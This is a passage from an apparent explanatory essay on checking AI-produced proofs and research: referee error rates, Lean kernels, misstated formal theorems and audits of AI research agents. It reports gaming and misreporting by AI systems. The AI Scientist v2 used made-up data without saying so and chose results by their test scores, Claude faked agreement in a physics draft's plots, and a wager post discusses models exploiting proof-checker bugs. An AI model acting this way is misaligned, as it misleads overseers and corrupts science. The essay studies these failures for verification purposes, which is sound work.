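All these grades are accurate only if the experts judged correctly. First Proof's results don't show how often referees accept wrong proofs. Measuring that would require mixing in proofs with known errors without telling the referees.

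Experts make mistakes in comparable work. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for testing AI, each with a definite answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by Epoch AI, FrontierMath's publisher, that found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12. An AI-assisted review a month earlier had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The problems had been in use for testing leading models. The 42% figure does not measure how often referees make mistakes, because writing a problem and its answer is a different job from refereeing a proof.

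How much referees' mistakes matter depends on p, the share of the system's answers that are right. Suppose two independent referees must both approve a proof, and each passes 20% of wrong proofs and never rejects a right one. If the system is right 90% of the time, more than 99% of the approved proofs would be right. If it is right 3% of the time and submits an answer to every problem, only 44% would be. The same two referees' approvals would therefore almost always be correct in a test like First Proof, but often wrong on the hardest open problems.

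It is also doubtful that the graders' errors are independent. Two specialists with the same training may both accept a proof whose hardest step is called standard but not proved, each assuming that the missing argument exists.

Developers sometimes report results that no outside expert has graded. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues write that their system, Ansatz, passed all ten second-batch problems under their own criterion. In nine cases a model accepted a full solution, including one to the metric geometry problem that none of the four systems solved in June. They state that these outcomes differ from expert validation.

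First Proof tests only the last stage of research, however accurate its referees are. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues note that most of the important work in mathematics is figuring out what the question is and building a framework for answering it. The contributors had done that before any AI system saw the problems, and had also established that each problem had an answer short enough for a referee to read.

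## Proofs checked by computer: what the check covers and leaves out

A program checks the steps of a formal proof, so the proof can be too long for a referee to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes such a proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

### How Lean checks a small theorem

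Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has used the example that the square of an odd number is odd. One way to write it is:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m) := by
  rintro ⟨k, rfl⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The line beginning with "theorem" is the formal statement. The last two lines are the proof, which writes the odd number as 2k + 1 and its square as 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The word "ring" calls a program that does the algebra and confirms that (2k + 1)² and 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 both equal 4k² + 4k + 1.

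Lean expands these lines into elementary logical steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass this trusted component. If the author had written 2k² + k by mistake, the two sides would be 4k² + 4k + 1 and 4k² + 2k + 1, and Lean would reject the proof. It would do so even if the algebra program had a bug, because the kernel checks whatever that program produces.

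The kernel checks every step of a proof, however long the proof is, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. The programmer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in theory, only the proof's existence matters once the statement is correct. In practice, people may have to update proofs about software when the software changes, and complicated proofs can use vast amounts of memory.

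People who write proofs in Lean rarely start from scratch. They can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof of a given formal statement. In the earlier example, 1% of all answers were right, and the checker accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, so only about 9% of the answers it accepted were right. If it accepted one wrong answer in a million instead, 99.99% of accepted answers would be right. That share would stay above 99.9% even if the checker rejected 80% of right answers, which could happen if a system often found valid arguments that it couldn't write in Lean.

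A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. Suppose one in a hundred wrong answers comes with a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one, nobody notices the difference, and 5% of right answers are rejected. Then only about 49% of accepted answers are right, however good the kernel is.

### A statement that is almost Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives this near miss:

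```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who asked only for a proof would never get one, but a system told to prove or disprove the statement could return a valid one-line disproof, much like the trivial answers to misread Erdős problems.

A different mistake could make the theorem too easy to prove. Suppose the translator correctly restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but writes that the claim holds for some n of at least 3, instead of for every such n. The formal statement would look almost the same, but the kernel would accept a proof for n = 4 alone, which Fermat found in the 17th century.

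According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), no proof is better than a valid proof of the wrong statement. The essay still presents formal methods as a form of scalable oversight, because checking the formal translation of a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person has to check one short statement instead of hundreds of pages.

Computer checking saves less work when the statement itself depends on many new definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. He also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently verified in Lean. The definitions it needs take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

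He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. That makes sense, since an accidental slip in a definition would probably make such a precise classification false, and so impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't protect against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results. Buzzard counts about 38 of these (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result.

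Sometimes the original question has several reasonable translations. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which can have several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*), and says that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. This gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

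Alpöge's proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. The release contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. There was no readable paper because, as Alpöge explained according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. First Proof's referees read at most about eight pages a day, and at that rate one person would need more than a century to read them.

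Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially an AI-written one:

- Does the formal statement match the intended one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four and expressed full confidence in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

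The statement was the easy part because it existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

Compiling a very long proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and each got the same exported proof file.

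Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it appears to prove. For example, someone could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. A program called Comparator guards against this. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives a small example. A trusted challenge file leaves two blanks, one for a number called "large" and one for a proof that 37 is less than that number. A solution can fill them with 38 and a proof that 37 is less than 38, but it can't change what must be proved.

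For the Riemann proof, the community wrote a file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool both found that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same as the one in that file.

Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions critics who found vacuous definitions in the middle of the proof. A vacuous definition there can only affect how the theorem is proved, and the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem as stated. Such a definition would be serious in the statement itself, where it could make the theorem empty.

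### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's question about kernel bugs had a recent precedent. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

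de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. An independent kernel called nanoda also passed the proof, because that copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug of its own. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the case to question the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no instance where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. But these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show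 that nanoda had ever caught an error in ordinary use.

Two kernels with independent errors would very rarely accept the same random invalid proof, but the false Collatz proof was built to fit the bugs in both kernels.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another trick, which exploited a bug in how Lean cuts up text and didn't involve the kernel. One way of evaluating a tiny slice gave an empty string and another gave the whole text, a contradiction that could be used to prove anything. The fake proof displayed a checkmark, but asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions revealed one that isn't among Lean's three standard axioms.

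The communities checked the Riemann proof with Lean's official kernel and several others, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. As de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug. Con-ron is written in another programming language, so the same bug is unlikely to affect it.

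These two aren't fully independent of what they check. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have had to pass the other kernels. In Rubinstein's own run, nanoda checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors, and the proof relied only on the three standard axioms.

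Kernel bugs could matter more if developers train models against Lean, because training would reward exploiting a bug as much as proving the theorem. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager, one bettor expects such training to lead models to exploit bugs, because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being asked. Keeping kernels up to date and checking each proof with several of them should reduce the risk, but can't rule out unknown bugs.

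### The draft that people could read

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo says he didn't use AI, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found using different AI models.

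Those reports don't establish that Masullo's method fails. AI reviewers raise many false alarms, and authors can often repair a real gap. Number 10 quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript was still in major revision.

At First Proof's rate, a referee would need about 117 working days to read the draft once. The written versions of Alpöge's proof were more than 250 times as long, but volunteers confirmed the formal proof in about a day. The draft has the advantage that a specialist can object to a particular lemma and consider whether the idea behind it can be saved.

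### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Many AI results come with both a paper and a Lean proof. The Lean proof may be valid even if the paper's argument is wrong, which readers may not realize. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

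The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's argument was wrong. Bastounis and colleagues point out that judging a system only on whether Lean accepts the proof rewards it for replacing a bad argument with a good one. The system may also replace a good argument with a different good one.

The main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September that it had proved that a solution can break down, or "blow up", in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. It published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

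Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper's argument differs from the Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. The paper also uses one measure of the velocity to bound an integral involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean proof bounds the integral differently, and its bound also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place.

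The researchers explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct, but they accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is true. The Lean proof works with five derivatives, so the theorem doesn't depend on the paper's stronger lemma. But the Lean check is no evidence for that lemma, and anyone who wants to use it elsewhere would need to check it separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is in general. A translator has to resolve ambiguities, which can require solving a mathematical problem first. For example, the phrase "the smallest counterexample to the conjecture" refers to something only if the conjecture is false.

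They measure this difficulty by comparing it with the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can answer that correctly in every case. But one can run the given program and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". The answer is eventually right, though one may never know whether it has reached that point. This takes one layer of successive approximation, so the halting problem has an index of 1. Harder problems require approximations of approximations, and each extra layer raises the index by one. By the theorem, no finite number of layers is enough to resolve ambiguities in mathematical text.

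This rules out a translation program that always works, but it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers. The theorem concerns the hardest possible texts, and authors usually write to be understood. The two mismatches are better evidence about current practice, although two examples from one project can't establish a failure rate.

Buzzard is asking whether the theorem is correct, so his questions don't depend on the written and formal proofs matching. Torres observes that the dispute doesn't arise for the Riemann proof. It has no written version, so people have only the statement left to check.

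### What formal proofs cost, and what they can reach

Translating known mathematics into proofs a computer can check has become much faster. Hales says the formal proof of his theorem on stacking spheres, an early test of formalization, took about 20 years of human work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

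Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. But in a statement quoted in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), Buzzard also wrote that AI formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on.

Finding new proofs is harder. The best system solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Each attempt to prove or disprove a conjecture could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the formal statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An automatic translator wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem.

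The system worked in one isolated environment and Comparator checked the submission in another, so a model that tampered with its own copy of Lean couldn't change the result of the check. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the Lean kernel, Comparator and the isolation software, but nobody has to referee the proofs.

Requiring proofs in Lean raises the false rejection rate. A model may find a correct argument but run out of time or money before it can write it in Lean. This is especially likely when the argument uses standard results that Mathlib doesn't contain, because the model must prove those as well. Some problems can't be included because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state them.

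Size is also becoming a problem. According to de Moura, one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of using independent kernels won't scale that far.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them. A readable proof that an idealized frictionless fluid can blow up came first. A proof of blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations without an external force came second; its general strategy was clear, but the paper needed more work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

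Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A checked proof may be enough for those purposes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But Torres reports that he added that 17 million lines wouldn't satisfy mathematicians and that distilling the ideas would take years.

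Mathematicians have used Lean to settle doubts about a proof before. Fields medalist Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own theorems. A Lean presentation (2026) recounts how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had devised the argument himself, so at least one person could explain its main ideas.

Others think a proof without an explanation leaves out much of a mathematician's job. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem whose proof he knew would be straightforward once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that there should be such a theorem and finding the concepts to express it.

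In a September post about the Navier-Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. An answer would not radically change weather prediction, so much of the problem's value lay in what people might learn by solving it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) described a related change in publishing, in which researchers had begun using Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim theorems before explaining them properly.

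The Riemann proof has become easier to study. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has also used AI to draft a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, so nobody can yet use it to check the whole argument.

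A certificate is enough for someone who only needs to apply the theorem. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were certified, a mathematician could use the bounds on the primes that follow from it without understanding the proof. But a mathematician who wants to know whether the proof's method would work on another problem needs to understand it.

Understanding a proof also helps people catch misstatements of the theorem. In the altered version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader who followed the proof would notice that it dealt only with n = 4. If nobody can read the proof, people can catch such an error only by reading the statement carefully.

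### Claims that have no formal statement

Lean can check what follows from a measurement but not the measurement itself. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover with a drug and 40 of 100 recover without it. A formal proof could show that, if the drug did nothing and doctors assigned it at random, a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred. But it couldn't show that the doctors assigned the drug at random or recorded the recoveries correctly. The proof would have to assume both, and Lean would accept it even if those assumptions were false.

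The same is true of a claim about cause and effect. If doctors had given the drug mostly to healthier patients, the gap could come from that choice instead of the drug. Someone could write a formal model in which the drug is the only difference between the groups, and every deduction from it could be valid, but checking whether the model fits the hospital requires evidence from the hospital.

Importance cannot be stated formally, even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom call their choice of 68 problems very personal and subjective, and warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. Even if Lean had certified every theorem in OpenAI's October release, mathematicians would still have to decide which of the 722 manuscripts to read first.

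## AI in empirical science: reviewer experiments, audits and case reports

In empirical science, expert peer reviewers check a manuscript before a journal publishes it, and other researchers may later repeat the experiment or try to use its result. AI systems now analyse data and write papers too, and their overseers mostly rely on the same checks. A proof checker such as Lean can't verify whether a hospital really assigned a drug at random.

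### Errors that journals planted

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ, a general medical journal, reported an experiment in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

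William Baxt and colleagues got a similar result the same year at an emergency medicine journal. They sent about 200 reviewers a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors, and the reviewers found about a third of them. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the later papers they averaged 2.71 and 3.0. Training made little difference.

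An earlier report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), looked more promising at first. Trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was gone six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Reviewers who reject more papers without finding more errors lower the false acceptance rate only by raising the false rejection rate.

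One of the BMJ's reviewers objected to this way of counting in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. A reviewer like this finds few of the errors but still reaches the right verdict. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, 117 reviewers recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. Low recall therefore need not mean a high false acceptance rate, but an author who fixes only the listed errors will leave the others in the paper.

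Editors also usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 29% of the major errors independently, together they would find 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to see than others. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, reviewers most often caught the same flaw, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

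The best model on SPOT, the test built from published papers, found 21% of the known errors in one reading. That figure isn't really comparable with these reviewers' rate, which doesn't look much better, because SPOT's papers came from ten fields and their errors had already got past reviewers once.

### Why scientists repeat experiments

A reviewer sees only what the authors wrote down. Someone who repeats the experiment collects new data, so an unlucky sample or a mislabelled test tube in the first study won't affect the second.

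Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and an experiment supports 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They get 80 right positive results and 45 wrong ones, so 64% of the positive results are right. Other laboratories can filter out most of the wrong results by repeating all 125 experiments, without a reviewer having to find any errors. This time, 64 of the true hypotheses and about two of the false ones pass, which raises the share that are right to 97%.

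The calculation assumes that the two studies go wrong independently. If doctors at both hospitals gave a drug mainly to healthier patients, the second study would repeat the first one's mistake. Researchers therefore often prefer to retest a claim with a different method.

A laboratory can also discover that a result is false by building its next experiment on it. That experiment will often fail, and someone may go back to find out why. This can take years, and it only catches errors in results that somebody wants to use.

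Because of these later checks, science could manage with reviewers who miss most errors. It also relied on authors to check their own work before reviewers saw it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that every publication system assumes authors have done this. That assumption fails when one person's AI agents produce more than the person can read.

### Rating an AI report statement by statement

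Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Kosmos links every statement in its reports to a piece of code or a paper, so a reader can trace its source.

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports. The experts couldn't see the code or the papers Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

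| Type of statement | Rated accurate | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages. There were only nineteen interpretations, but a gap this large between interpretation and data analysis would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that its claims were often too strong.

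In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It correctly found that molecules called nucleotides changed most, and its estimates almost exactly matched those in a study it hadn't seen. It then concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides rather than making new ones, because it found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for new ones. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and researchers would have needed measurements over time to tell which process was running faster. An expert who reran the code would have got the same numbers and might not have noticed the problem.

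A typical Kosmos finding contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong. If the errors were independent, all 25 would be right only about 0.3% of the time. Many of the wrong claims may be unimportant, but a reader has to know the subject to tell which ones matter.

Checking also takes a lot of expert time. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a full Kosmos run represents 4.1 months of expert work, allowing two hours for each data analysis and 15 minutes for each paper read. Each finding rests on eight or nine of the agents' tasks. If an expert took two hours to repeat each task, checking a single finding would take about 17 hours. This is much less than repeating the whole run, but it leaves out the analyses that Kosmos tried and didn't report.

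The researchers did more to check the finding they considered most novel. Kosmos had compared brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months and proposed that ageing neurons in one vulnerable region lose enzymes called flippases, which exposes a surface molecule that signals immune cells to remove the neuron. The researchers first found the same pattern, with a smaller effect, in another group's data. They then had their data analysis agent repeat the analysis several times, which could reveal a coding error but not a peculiarity of the mice. Human data showed a similar trend.

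The other group's data make the pattern much more credible. But all these datasets measure gene activity, so they don't show that immune cells remove the neurons. Testing that would take an experiment, which might mean a two-year wait if it needed aged mice.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task that couldn't be in the models' training data. Each item was a string of coloured shapes, and a program had to learn the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it.

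In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers used for the final scoring, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It hadn't used the scoring data for training. In these runs it had often replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Luo and colleagues could tell that the scores were impossible, but a reader who didn't know about the reversed answers would have seen only an excellent result.

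The researchers also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. A system should choose without looking at the final test scores, because the best of several scores is partly luck. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their earlier scores. When the final scores followed the same order, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate. When the researchers reversed the order of the final scores and changed nothing else, it chose that candidate 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory showed the same bias more weakly, and its rate of choosing the lowest-ranked candidate rose from 1% to 10%.

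Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects for four kinds of flaw: unsuitable test datasets, leaked test data, misused measures of success and selective reporting. For each kind, half of the projects contained the flaw.

| What the auditor read | Flawed projects it passed | Sound projects it flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 53% | 44% | 51% |
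| The paper, logs and code | 22% | 30% | 74% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. If one project in ten were sound, about 10% of the projects it passed would be sound. With the logs and code, the figure would be 26%, still far too low to rely on.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was never among the strongest models, and a current one would probably do better with the same material. But a better reviewer would detect little more selective reporting from the paper alone, because if a system runs five experiments and writes up one, the other four aren't in the paper.

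The audit doesn't show how well logs work when a system leaves something out of them. Leaked data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added these flaws by hand and, for leaked data, changed the logs to match. This limit matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Some errors occur before the analysis starts. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes a test in which a team asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents gget virus, a conventional program that always returns the same records for the same request. Someone reading the analysis later would have had trouble noticing that sequences were missing, so preventing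 this error was much easier than catching it.

### A physics draft that looked finished

Audits give error rates but little information about how an overseer finds a particular error. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximation for how often each value occurs breaks down near one value, and Schwartz wanted to correct it there. He chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve himself. He gave Claude only written instructions and never edited its files.

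By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz thought it looked professional until he read it closely. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the mistakes behind the mismatch.

A later plot included an uncertainty band around the prediction. Claude had left out one of the three sources of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. After a few days of corrections, Claude reported no more errors when asked to double-check. Schwartz says the correct plot in the published paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader couldn't have told them apart by how plausible they looked.

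| Error | What exposed it | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Plots adjusted to agree or look smooth | Schwartz read the draft and questioned details | Several days of back and forth |
| Wrong central formula | Schwartz worked out which part was wrong | Hours of his time |
| Bugs in equations and code | Standard tests that Schwartz chose and Claude ran | About five minutes of Claude's time per test |
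| Terms missing from some calculations | Schwartz checked work that three models had approved | Part of a week of cross-checking |

The most serious error was in the central formula, because all the later results depended on it. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. Finding the error took far more expertise than asking for the repair. Once Schwartz had confirmed it, he needed only a short instruction to get Claude to derive the right formula and redo the calculations.

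The standard tests, such as checking that a new formula agrees with older results where both should hold, took less work. Claude didn't know which tests to run, but it could run each one as soon as Schwartz named it, and each revealed bugs. A student who didn't know the method might have taken two weeks over a single test.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong, and he found that agreement among all three models was a good sign. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, so someone who relied on their agreement would have published those mistakes.

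Even with all this checking, the project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that doing the work by himself would have taken three to five months. But he already knew how to do it, and a reader who couldn't have derived the formula would have had little reason to doubt it.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Alex Lupsasca describes another physics case where knowing the answer helped. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about waves around a rotating black hole, and after five minutes it replied that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca had recently found three, so he caught the error at once. He gave a new copy of the model an easier version of the problem first, and it found the right symmetries for the original equation in 18 minutes.

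Anyone with the right training can test a proposed symmetry by applying it to the equation, but to check the claim that no symmetries exist, they would have to repeat the whole search. An overseer without Lupsasca's result might well have accepted the first answer, that there were none, and stopped.

### Predictions that a laboratory could test

In some parts of biology, such as protein design, an experiment can show whether each answer is right without an expert having to judge the reasoning. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of the proteins that Claude Mythos Preview designed to attach to a protein called RBX1 did so. In an earlier competition, human entrants had a success rate of 3.7%.

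The two rates come from separate rounds of testing, so the difference may not be entirely due to the designer. But the test is useful at either rate. A laboratory would have to test about 27 designs per success at 3.7%, and two or three at 40%. If the test rarely passes a protein that doesn't bind, wrong designs cost money but don't mislead anyone. However, the test measures only binding, and a protein can bind to its target and still be useless as a drug.

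Comparison with a laboratory's own analysis is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5 analysed raw instrument files from a contract laboratory and calculated a compound's purity as 96.4%, close to the laboratory's 96.33%. This suggests that Claude read the files correctly. But both analyses started from the same files, so if someone had put the wrong compound in the machine, both would have given the same wrong answer.

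Explanations are harder to test than single predictions. Bubeck and colleagues' collection includes a case from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. When his laboratory treated human immune cells with 2-DG, a sugar-like compound that interferes with how cells use glucose, one inflammatory type of cell became more common. For years the team didn't know why. GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism from a figure of the results. In a related case, it predicted that briefly treating immune cells with 2-DG while engineering them to attack cancer would make them better at killing cancer cells. The prediction matched the results of an experiment that Unutmaz's laboratory had already done but not published.

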